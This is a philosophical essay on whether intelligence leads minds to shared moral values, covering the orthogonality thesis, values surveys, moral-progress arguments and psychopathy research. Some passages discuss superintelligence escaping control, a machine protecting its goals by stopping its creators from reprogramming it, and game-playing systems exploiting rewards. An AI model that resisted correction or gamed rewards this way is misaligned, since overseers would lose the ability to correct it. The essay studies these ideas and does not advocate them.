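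### Whether general intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence but object to its use in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI could escape human control. They say the claim about control relies on a different sense of "intelligence", the general ability that humans have, which includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. For instance, an adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

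Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. It works out that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it can't win if someone turns it off, but it supposedly never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why it would have the first two insights but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this thought without concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to reach some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", an intelligent program will see that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. Häggström acknowledges that realists think some things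 are better whatever an agent's goals are, but says that the program might understand this meaning and still not care.

Dung also argues that a superintelligence could understand morality without caring about it. It might give the best available answer to every moral question and write excellent ethics papers, but have no wish to follow its own advice. It might be perfectly able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. If it wanted only paperclips, it would want to do what morality requires only when that would produce more paperclips.

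This reply is convincing for a machine with one fixed goal, but humans seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that human final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. However, people also come to value things they once ignored, such as the welfare of fish, for their own sake, and it would be strange to call this a new way to get food. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems are so different that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans. This would preserve his conclusion about machines, but it leaves open whether intelligence and goals are independent in alien species that evolved as we did.

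### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, engineers could not remove a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity and leave everything else intact. Railton's evidence comes partly from psychopathy. Research indicates that psychopaths, whom popular culture portrays as cold and brilliant, have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes for themselves as well as for others.

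Some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, as Railton acknowledges, but they succeed by exploiting communities that other people have built. In trust games, experiments in which one person hands over money and relies on another to return some of it, manipulative people more often choose the strategy that economists call rational. No known human community consists mainly of people who play this way, and the communities that work together most effectively depart from this strategy the most. Railton argues that self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely in far more situations than cars that each keep their own to gain an advantage.

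This argument may be more relevant to aliens than to machines. Human engineers could give a machine the results of centuries of science, whereas an alien species has to build its own scientific community. Its members probably need to be honest with one another, notice when someone has been cheated and keep their agreements. But they could do all this and still care very little about outsiders or about members who can no longer contribute. For example, the household could let the forty die while still reporting its experiments honestly and sharing its data with every other household.

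The biographies of scientists provide little evidence about whether great ability and decency are related. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who opposed them, including Einstein, were Jewish and did not need exceptional intelligence to see the danger. Armstrong lists able scientists who did terrible things, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. His examples show that great ability does not guarantee decency, but they are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

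As Dung points out, Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so both he and Bostrom could be right. Minds with terrible goals might be possible but rare, if the usual ways of becoming intelligent also produce ethical sensitivity. That rarity would matter more for predictions about aliens than whether a paperclip maker is possible.

### An argument that superintelligence must be moral

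Häggström, a mathematician, sets out conditions under which the thesis would be false:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what they are will act on them.

He says these claims together would imply that we can expect a superintelligent paperclip maker to give up its goal, unless a universe full of paperclips happened to be morally ideal. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. If it were true, he says, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would try to make things better. That universe might not be benign for humans, though, because if the moral truth were that we should maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might convert our bodies into something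 that could feel more of it.

Dung considers a version of the argument that combines realism, the denial of moral scepticism and internalism. All three claims have considerable support. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent favoured internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower. Ordinary internalism is also weaker than Häggström's third claim. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) judged the criticisms of Bostrom's theory of AI goals, including one based on moral realism, "far from conclusive".

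Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about how any agent will behave. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalists can accept that this is possible. They can say, as they do of the amoralist, that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this would not change what it did.

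However, some internalists think that grasping a moral fact takes intelligence. On their view, someone who sincerely judges that killing is wrong has learned something about the world. A machine that cannot make this judgement therefore lacks knowledge that ordinary humans have, so it does not surpass us in every domain and is not fully superintelligent. Dung says that amoralists' failure to make genuine moral judgements is independent of their intelligence, but he needs a further argument for this because these internalists deny it.

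Dung could borrow a reply from Bostrom. A man who has never found anything funny could still run a successful comedy club if he had studied audiences so carefully that he could predict every laugh and book better acts than his rivals. He may fail to grasp something about jokes, but this doesn't harm his business. Similarly, a machine might predict exactly what the best moral philosophers would conclude, and lack only whatever would make it care. We could decide not to call it superintelligent, but it would be just as good at making paperclips. So Dung's reply succeeds if "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrow sense. If the word also covers moral understanding, these internalists may be right that no superintelligence has bad goals, but other minds could be equally powerful and have terrible goals.

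To get a more useful conclusion, internalists would have to show that a mind without moral understanding would also be worse at something it needed, such as physics or planning. Railton's evidence about psychopaths is relevant, although a human disorder may be weak evidence about minds that developed in other ways. Internalists would also have to explain how understanding and caring are connected. If a mind can understand that killing is wrong only if it already cares about others, then a species that does not care will never understand, however intelligent it becomes. Intelligence would lead different species to the same motives only if understanding came first and produced the caring, and internalism is compatible with either order.

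Another argument is that moral understanding is hard to avoid. A machine that planned to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to predict how humans would resist, and for that it would need to understand the morality that guides them. If this morality partly reflects objective truths, and anyone who understands these truths is moved by them, the machine would lose its motivation to harm us. A large part of Bostrom's graph would then be empty, because no mind could combine great intelligence with goals that are disastrous for humans.

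The weak point is the step from understanding what people believe to believing it oneself. An atheist historian can predict when medieval monks would have fasted without feeling any need to fast. A sufficiently powerful machine might also not need to predict us, just as a builder clearing a site does not need to predict the ants. Even if the argument works for machines on Earth, we can infer little from it about a distant civilization that has never met humans. That civilization would need to predict only its own members, so it would learn whatever morality they happened to have.

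### Possible minds and evolved species

Even if Bostrom's thesis is true, some kinds of mind could be much more common than others. Real chess games produce very few of the possible arrangements of pieces, because they all begin from the same position and follow the same rules. Evolution may likewise produce very few of the possible kinds of mind. Bostrom says it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury, disease, predators and the protection of its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for its own sake, so he thinks it could be far less like us than an alien would be.

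Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect nearly all evolved species to converge on similar values, because the thesis undermines only one argument for convergence, that intelligence by itself guarantees good values. It doesn't support the claim that alien values would be very different from ours. To assess that claim, we would need to know how species usually evolve and what usually happens when they reflect.

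Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an AI system's goals as a point that may move over time through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it will always come to rest in the same place. Häggström notes that there could also be a moderate number of resting places, or none. The same picture applies to species. If there were a few dozen resting places, two species that started with similar values might end up at the same one, while an artificial mind that started with very different values ended up at another.

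We have more evidence about artificial minds than about aliens, because people have built some. Dung points out that engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have skillfully pursued a pointless goal, circling indefinitely to collect points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung treats the reward as the system's final goal, which is debatable, since a system might instead learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward during training. He also leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Direct tests of AI models' values give more information about that question than game scores do.

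### Why agents protect their goals

Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maker considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. As Häggström explains, it needs some standard for comparing the two goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so it will judge them by which would lead to more paperclips. If it switches, nobody may be left to make paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its current goal. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity, and expects it in agents with almost any final goal. In Dung's example, a footballer who wants her team to win has a reason not to let this goal change, because she might then join the other side.

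The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not step back and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal, and must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that minds can have stable final goals of this kind, which they could not if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

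An agent may have good reasons to change its goals in special cases. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal. The paperclip maker agrees, because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or might already want to become more compassionate. Humans sometimes change their goals knowingly too. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Häggström thinks we are more changeable than his imagined machines partly because we do not clearly know what our final goals are.

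An agent can protect its goals and still make moral progress. An agent that promotes the good *de dicto* would protect that goal, but the goal would also give it a reason to keep studying ethics and to drop any project that turned out to be mistaken.

This matters for convergence because AI systems may eventually run either civilization. Suppose the household builds a machine to manage its affairs and gives it the goal of continuing the family line. Two centuries later, the household's philosophers conclude that the family ought to save individuals who can no longer have children. If the family still controlled the medicine, it might act on this conclusion. But the machine could follow the philosophers' arguments, find no error in them and keep giving the medicine to the fertile member. If the family tried to reprogram the machine, it would have a reason to stop them.

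The values of the household's civilization would then depend on what its engineers wanted, or managed to specify, when they handed over control. The same could happen on Earth. Armstrong notes that programmers may give a machine exactly the goals they had in mind and realise only later that they wanted something else. So two species that would have agreed after ten thousand years of reflection might hand over control after a few hundred, and their machines could spread with different goals. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to send out self-replicating probes and use the resources of much of the reachable universe, whatever its goals.

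Goal protection could also make convergence more likely. If both species built machines that wanted to find out what is best and do it, those machines would resist the selfishness and fatigue that might distract biological descendants. If there are moral truths the machines could discover, they might end up acting alike even if externalism is true. But this would work only if the two species' moral words referred to the same thing, since the household's engineers would presumably tell their machine to do what is dral.

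## What surveys and history show about moral agreement among humans

Humans are the only reflective species anyone has observed. They have produced a few thousand years of recorded moral argument and about forty years of international surveys. If reflection tends to lead minds to the same moral truths, we would expect some sign of convergence among humans, who share a planet, a biology and many of the same books.

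### Values across countries since 1981

Researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world about religion, family and morality since the early 1980s. They place each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and measures how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how freely people plan their own lives, rather than following obligations to kin. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, their descendants become more secular and self-expressive, and it describes humanity as "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression".

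Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that the distances between countries in the same surveys had grown, despite this apparent convergence. They used answers to the 40 questions about values asked in all seven waves, from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely these averages varied in each wave.

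The variation between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as important fell from 39 per cent when interviewers first asked to 18 per cent in the latest surveys, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

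Across all 40 questions, the change was much smaller. A country's average distance from the world median rose by about 0.003 per wave (a standardised effect of 0.05), or roughly 0.02 of the scale over the whole period. The largest percentages may also partly reflect which countries took part, since few did in the first wave. But Jackson and Medvedev found divergence even when they followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s into the 2000s. They found no significant further change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

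The two findings are compatible because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over roughly that period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both societies became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. This also fits the World Values Survey's finding that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable, since countries can stay in the same order while the gaps between them widen.

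The slower countries may yet catch up, because the scale stops at 1 and the gaps will have to close if every country keeps moving towards full acceptance. The slowdown in divergence could be an early sign of this, but it could equally mean that regions are settling at different levels. On the seven questions that divided countries most, average answers in Asia and Africa have stayed roughly stable. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Jackson and Medvedev caution that these patterns may be peculiar to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War.

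*After Postmaterialism* attributes the shift to self-expression to rising existential security, which roughly means that people can take their survival for granted. Ronald Inglehart, who wrote it and founded the survey, did not think the shift was inevitable. A realist might say that secure people think more clearly about ethics, while an anti-realist might say that security changes what people want. The surveys fit both explanations, and neither gives much reason to expect that security would affect another species the same way. The household that let forty of its members die might respond to safety and wealth by doing even more for its lineage.

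### Professional philosophers

Philosophers have thought about moral questions for longer than most people who answer surveys, so their views may be better evidence of where reflection leads. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in 2020, 23 per cent of those invited. Of those who answered the question about metaethics, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Respondents divided almost evenly over moral motivation.

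They also disagreed about which acts are right. Thirty-seven per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Thirty-two per cent favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some respondents chose more than one theory. Among those who chose exactly one, at least three in five are wrong if at most one of the three theories is correct.

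Specialists do not seem much closer to agreement. The table combines Bourget and Chalmers's figures with those Dung reports for metaethicists in the same survey. The specialists in the last row are normative ethicists.

| View | All respondents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62% | 65% |
| Motivational internalism | 41% | 41% |
| Motivational externalism | 39% | 45% |
| Eating meat is ordinarily wrong | 45% | 49% |

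Specialists and other philosophers differ far more in some other fields. Among philosophers of religion, 78 per cent are theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. This may be because religious people choose the field, and Bourget and Chalmers say that their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views.

Philosophers have also stayed divided. Bourget and Chalmers ran a similar survey in 2009, and support for realism in comparable departments rose only from 56 per cent that year to 60 per cent in 2020. Consequentialism and deontology each lost two or three points, support for virtue ethics stayed the same, and more people chose a combination or none of the three. Philosophers who answered both surveys seldom changed their minds.

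Philosophers' moral judgements can also depend on irrelevant factors, such as the order of the questions. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 67 per cent would if they saw the footbridge case first. This suggests that years of training do not eliminate the influences that realists would want reflection to remove. Bourget and Chalmers found that effects this strong were rare, however, so the result does not show that philosophers' views in general are arbitrary.

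### The argument from disagreement

The usual objection to moral realism is that moral inquirers have failed to converge. Disagreement among philosophers supports this objection more strongly than disagreement between countries does. Philosophers have read the same books and mostly know the same facts, so it is harder to blame their disagreement on ignorance.

However, philosophers also disagree about questions that almost certainly have objective answers. In the 2020 survey, 67 per cent favoured atheism and 19 per cent theism, yet hardly anyone concludes that there is no fact about whether God exists. Moral questions could also be objective but very hard. This is a good defence of realism, but it does not support the convergence claim. If moral truths are so hard to find that professional philosophers still disagree about them, we have little reason to be confident that two species would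 both find them.

The survey may exaggerate the disagreement, because its designers had no reason to include questions that philosophers consider settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. Respondents also agreed more on some practical questions than on theories. Eighty-two per cent thought abortion in the first trimester permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. It is unclear how much of this agreement comes from reflection, since more than half of the respondents worked in the United States and most of the others worked in other rich Western countries. Abortion is one of the seven questions on which countries have moved furthest apart.

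When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers what makes a life go well, 53 per cent favoured an objective list, on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Nineteen per cent favoured the satisfaction of desires, and 13 per cent favoured pleasure or other experiences. Philosophers from all three groups could support the same hospital, but they would want to use the resources of a galaxy in very different ways.

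Seventy per cent of respondents also accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If that is true of moral questions, disagreement could persist even among inquirers who make no mistakes.

### Huemer's argument from liberalization

Michael Huemer thinks the history of moral change supports realism, an argument that Hopster (2019) sets out and criticises in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. Huemer claims that over the centuries many societies have moved towards liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Rates of war and murder have fallen. Governments have abolished torture and outlawed slavery, women have won the vote, and democracy has spread.

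Huemer argued in 2016 that people can know some moral truths by intuition, though bias and dogma often mislead them. In his view, a few reformers see past the prejudices of their time, and their views spread because other people can partly recognise the same truths. He thinks this is why different societies move in the same direction on moral questions, much as they have in science.

Huemer thinks anti-realists cannot explain this pattern. Evolution is too slow to explain why the United States ended legal racial segregation in the 1960s. People learn their values from their culture, but that does not explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction, or why changes in attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women all fit a single ethical outlook. Reasoning by itself cannot explain it either. To extend concern from one's own tribe to outsiders, a person has to accept that there is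 no morally relevant difference between them. Logic alone does not establish this, so Huemer thinks we have to appeal to a moral intuition.

The findings about diverging values weaken his comparison with science. Universities in Pakistan and Australia teach the same physics, but the two countries' views on divorce and obedience have moved further apart. The findings do not directly refute him, because they cover only forty years and the largest differences concern sex, family and death rather than violence or slavery.

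### Explaining liberalization without moral truth

Hopster accepts that the trend is real, though less robust than Huemer suggests, and argues that anti-realists can explain it better. First, the changes were not independent. Opponents of slavery often opposed racism too, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Societies also influenced one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and India's independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations in 1948, after the Second World War had shown them all what disregard for human rights could lead to.

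Some of this influence was coercive. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that Britain pressed many other countries to abolish slavery and that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. In the nineteenth century, the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. The Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. This fits well with J. L. Mackie's 1977 argument that people tend to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

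Shared technology and wealth could also have pushed societies in the same direction. Societies that industrialise face similar problems, such as how strangers of different ethnic groups can work together, and these often have similar solutions. Finally, humans share a psychology. They tend to conform to the people around them, and they dislike being inconsistent. Hopster gives the example of a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. When a friend asks what the difference is, he has to find one or change his mind about something. If he changes his mind, his dislike of inconsistency can explain why, without any appeal to moral truth.

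Consistency alone does not explain why moral concern has expanded. The dog owner could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is fine, and Hopster concedes that societies have sometimes become less inclusive. He therefore adds that moral views change when a society starts listening to people it had excluded, and that the change has come mainly from groups demanding their due rather than from experts solving difficult moral problems.

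Hopster's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained momentum. Hopster cites Pleasants (2010), who argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour in a growing market economy offered a competitive alternative to slavery. Hopster concludes that changing economic conditions explain the timing, and that a moral truth adds nothing to the explanation.

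Realists can accept this account of the timing. People who profit from slavery have a strong motive not to see that it is wrong, so when slavery became easier to replace, that motive weakened and more people could recognise the truth. This reply seems reasonable, but if both sides can explain abolition equally well, abolition gives little support to either.

Groups that cannot speak for themselves may provide a better test. If moral insight drives progress, they should benefit too, but if progress depends on people demanding their due, they should mostly miss out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. If animal suffering matters, this is an enormous moral failure in the same period in which Huemer sees progress. Realists can answer that cheap meat is another source of bias, and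 that nearly half of philosophers now think eating meat is wrong. So far, though, the treatment of animals fits Hopster's explanation better.

### How realists explain the disagreement that remains

Hopster writes that realists can attribute moral disagreement to different circumstances, disputes about non-moral facts, and cultural bias. All three could help explain why people disagree about divorce. Divorce may do more harm in a country where a divorced woman has no way to support herself. People who believe that God forbids divorce disagree with atheists about a non-moral fact. Others may never have questioned what their parents taught them.

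Hong Kong and Canada are some evidence against the first explanation, because their incomes rose together while their views on homosexuality diverged. Religion looks more important, since Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar religious profiles had more similar values even after accounting for wealth and location. If religious disagreements ended, some moral disagreements might end too.

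None of this explains much of the disagreement among philosophers, most of whom are atheists living in rich countries. Realists have to say that many of them are biased or have unreliable intuitions. That may be true, but realists need a way to identify the unreliable philosophers other than by their conclusions.

### Whether present agreement would last

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the moral agreement humans now have would last through much more reflection. Much of it concerns things people value as means, such as health and wealth. Two groups might both want to cure easily curable diseases and then end extreme poverty, but could eventually find that the best future for one rules out the best future for the other. People also have reasons to hide unusual moral views, since they can lose friends and business partners by expressing them.

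They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compare it to walking. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but we can infer little from this about where they will be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about a mile and three-quarters after a hundred miles.

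This analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If both were heading for the same mountain, they would get closer as they walked, and realists think moral truth is like that mountain. Philosophers have presumably thought about morality more than most people, and they still disagree. But even they may not have got very far, so their disagreement is only modest evidence against a moral truth that would draw people together.

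Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. We judge the past by present values, so history will look like progress to us whichever way it went. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. People in those worlds could also have seen their history as steady improvement.

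Some moral theories also imply that things have got worse in important ways. Total utilitarians value additional happy lives, so they may regret that families have become smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people.

### Why human societies are not independent trials

The best human evidence on whether separate species would converge would come from societies that had developed separately, but none exist. All humans descend from common ancestors, and most societies have traded with, conquered or copied others. Counting neighbouring societies as separate cases when they influence one another exaggerates the evidence, which social scientists call Galton's problem. Jackson and Medvedev adjusted for the influence of geography, but no adjustment can remove shared ancestry.

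The peoples of the Americas provide the closest thing to an independent test of whether values converge, because they had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than ten thousand years before 1492. But they and Eurasians inherited the same kind of brain, long childhood and need for one another's help, which could explain any similarity in their values. As evidence of what aliens would value, all of human history is therefore closer to one test than to many.

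Human societies share a common ancestry and centuries of contact, which limits the evidence from agreement more than the evidence from disagreement. We cannot tell whether societies that agree would have done so without that shared background. Disagreement despite it makes agreement harder to expect from species that have only the ability to reason in common, unless human disagreements come from something peculiar to humans, such as loyalty to rival groups. A species without rival groups might settle its own moral disputes quickly, but could still settle them in favour of the lineage.

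## Studies of people who judge something wrong and do it anyway

Patrick, who reasons well about morality but doesn't care about it, is imaginary. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for real people like him in prisons and neurology clinics, and have checked whether people who study ethics behave better than other people. A single real person like Patrick would refute the simple form of motivational internalism. The studies also give a rough idea of how strongly moral beliefs motivate humans.

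### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, deceit, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt or empathy. Clinicians usually assess offenders for it using the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which gives a score from 0 to 40 based on interviews and records.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients. He gave them a task first used with children. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Most adults also separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention in this way, but Blair's psychopathic patients did not. Blair thought that because they lacked empathy, they could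 not see a victim's suffering as a reason against hitting, and so regarded hitting as merely against the rules.

The patients' mistakes don't fit this explanation very well. Someone who thinks hitting is only against the rules should say it would be fine with permission. But the patients tended to say that nothing on the list would be fine, even with permission. Blair suggested they wanted to seem reformed so they would get out sooner. Levy notes that their answers could equally mean they saw every rule as a moral one.

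In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to seem reformed. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out that half, so that a prisoner could not make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. Intelligence was a much better predictor, and Levy reports that it explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. However, prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did worse, which gives some support to Blair's idea about empathy.

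*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared the moral judgments of 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with those of 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas about harming someone, usually to save others. In seven the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, and in 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and there was no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.81). The groups also scored similarly on a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing.

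The study does not firmly establish the claim in its title. With only 14 psychopathic men, it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where a personal harm would benefit others, the psychopathic men were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to do it. The men were also asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted whether they said they would do something, but not whether they found it acceptable. This is better evidence that people can share a moral judgement and differ in how much it moves them. But the participants were students who varied in psychopathic traits, not diagnosed offenders, and they only imagined what they would do.

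Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They found that psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning. Researchers measure moral reasoning by asking, for example, which considerations matter most when a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Psychopathy would therefore account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's choices and about 1 per cent in their reasoning.

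Some psychopathic traits may matter more than the overall score. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) studied 191 undergraduates, whose results were also included in the earlier analysis. More selfish and manipulative students tended to reason in a less principled way (a correlation of −0.29), but more impulsive students did not.

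Psychopathy also seems to affect how people think about victims. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more permissible than other prisoners did. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) found that, among 222 male offenders, the more psychopathic men cared less about fairness and preventing harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss such differences because they test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for the victim. Psychopathic people generally seem to know moral rules about as well as others do, but to give less weight to harm to victims, which is one of the main reasons for having those rules.

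### Patients with frontal brain damage

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies argues that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, are real counterexamples to internalism. One of them, whom researchers call EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from this area. He then lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Yet when Saver and Damasio (1991) gave him hypothetical moral dilemmas, he reasoned about them at least as well as most people.

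Roskies also relies on measurements of skin conductance. When most people see a disturbing picture, such as a mutilated body, they sweat slightly and their skin conducts electricity better. In Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), a handful of patients with this kind of damage looked at such pictures without this response. Roskies takes the missing response as evidence that the patients' moral judgements do not motivate them. She thinks internalists must therefore either weaken their view until it is no longer interesting or keep a substantial claim that these patients show to be false.

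The evidence that the patients lack motivation is thin. Yang doubts that skin conductance measures motivation, and in the 1990 experiment the patients did respond when the researchers asked them to describe the pictures aloud. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) also disputes whether the neuropsychological findings support Roskies's conclusion. The patients' moral judgements may also be impaired. Cima and colleagues point out that patients with this damage are unusually willing to endorse harming one person directly to save several others.

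These patients also make bad decisions in many areas of life, including about their own interests. An internalist who claims only that moral judgments motivate practically rational people can therefore exclude these patients. They are also poor models for advanced aliens, because a species whose members all managed their affairs as EVR did would probably never develop interstellar travel. Psychopathic offenders are more relevant, since some of them pursue their own goals competently, at least for a while.

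### Whether they make genuine moral judgements

Internalists can answer all of this evidence by saying that these people use moral words only in the inverted-commas sense, to report what others call wrong. The philosopher Michael Cholbi similarly answered Roskies by denying that the patients have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that Cholbi could not explain the patients' behavior without attributing moral beliefs to them.

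The reply looks stronger when applied to the prisoners. Levy observes that Aharoni and colleagues told them how many acts were wrong, which turned the task into predicting how most people would sort the list. An anthropologist could do this for a culture whose morality she rejects. Unlike most people who give the inverted-commas reply, Levy does not assume that moral beliefs must motivate those who hold them. He makes the more ordinary claim that psychopaths don't believe some of the things they say. He predicts that if researchers asked the right questions and removed any reason to make a good impression, psychopaths would deny that certain moral rules bind them.

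*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's grasp of society's standards, it should have had the same relation to both sets of answers. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. Some of them may therefore be acting on unusual moral views when they hurt people, rather than ignoring their own judgement.

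Better experiments of this kind could tell us more about what psychopathic people believe, but no behavioural result could refute the inverted-commas reply by itself. Suppose a man said in private, with nothing to gain, that cruelty was wrong, gave good reasons and applied them sensibly to new cases, yet tortured animals without any sign of reluctance. An internalist could still deny that he sincerely judged cruelty wrong, because internalists count motivation as part of what makes such a judgement sincere. Researchers could record his words and actions, but they would need a theory of what counts as a moral judgement to decide whether he had made one.

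Externalists can protect their view in much the same way. If every person tested were motivated by their moral judgements, externalists could say that nearly all humans happen to want to do what is right.

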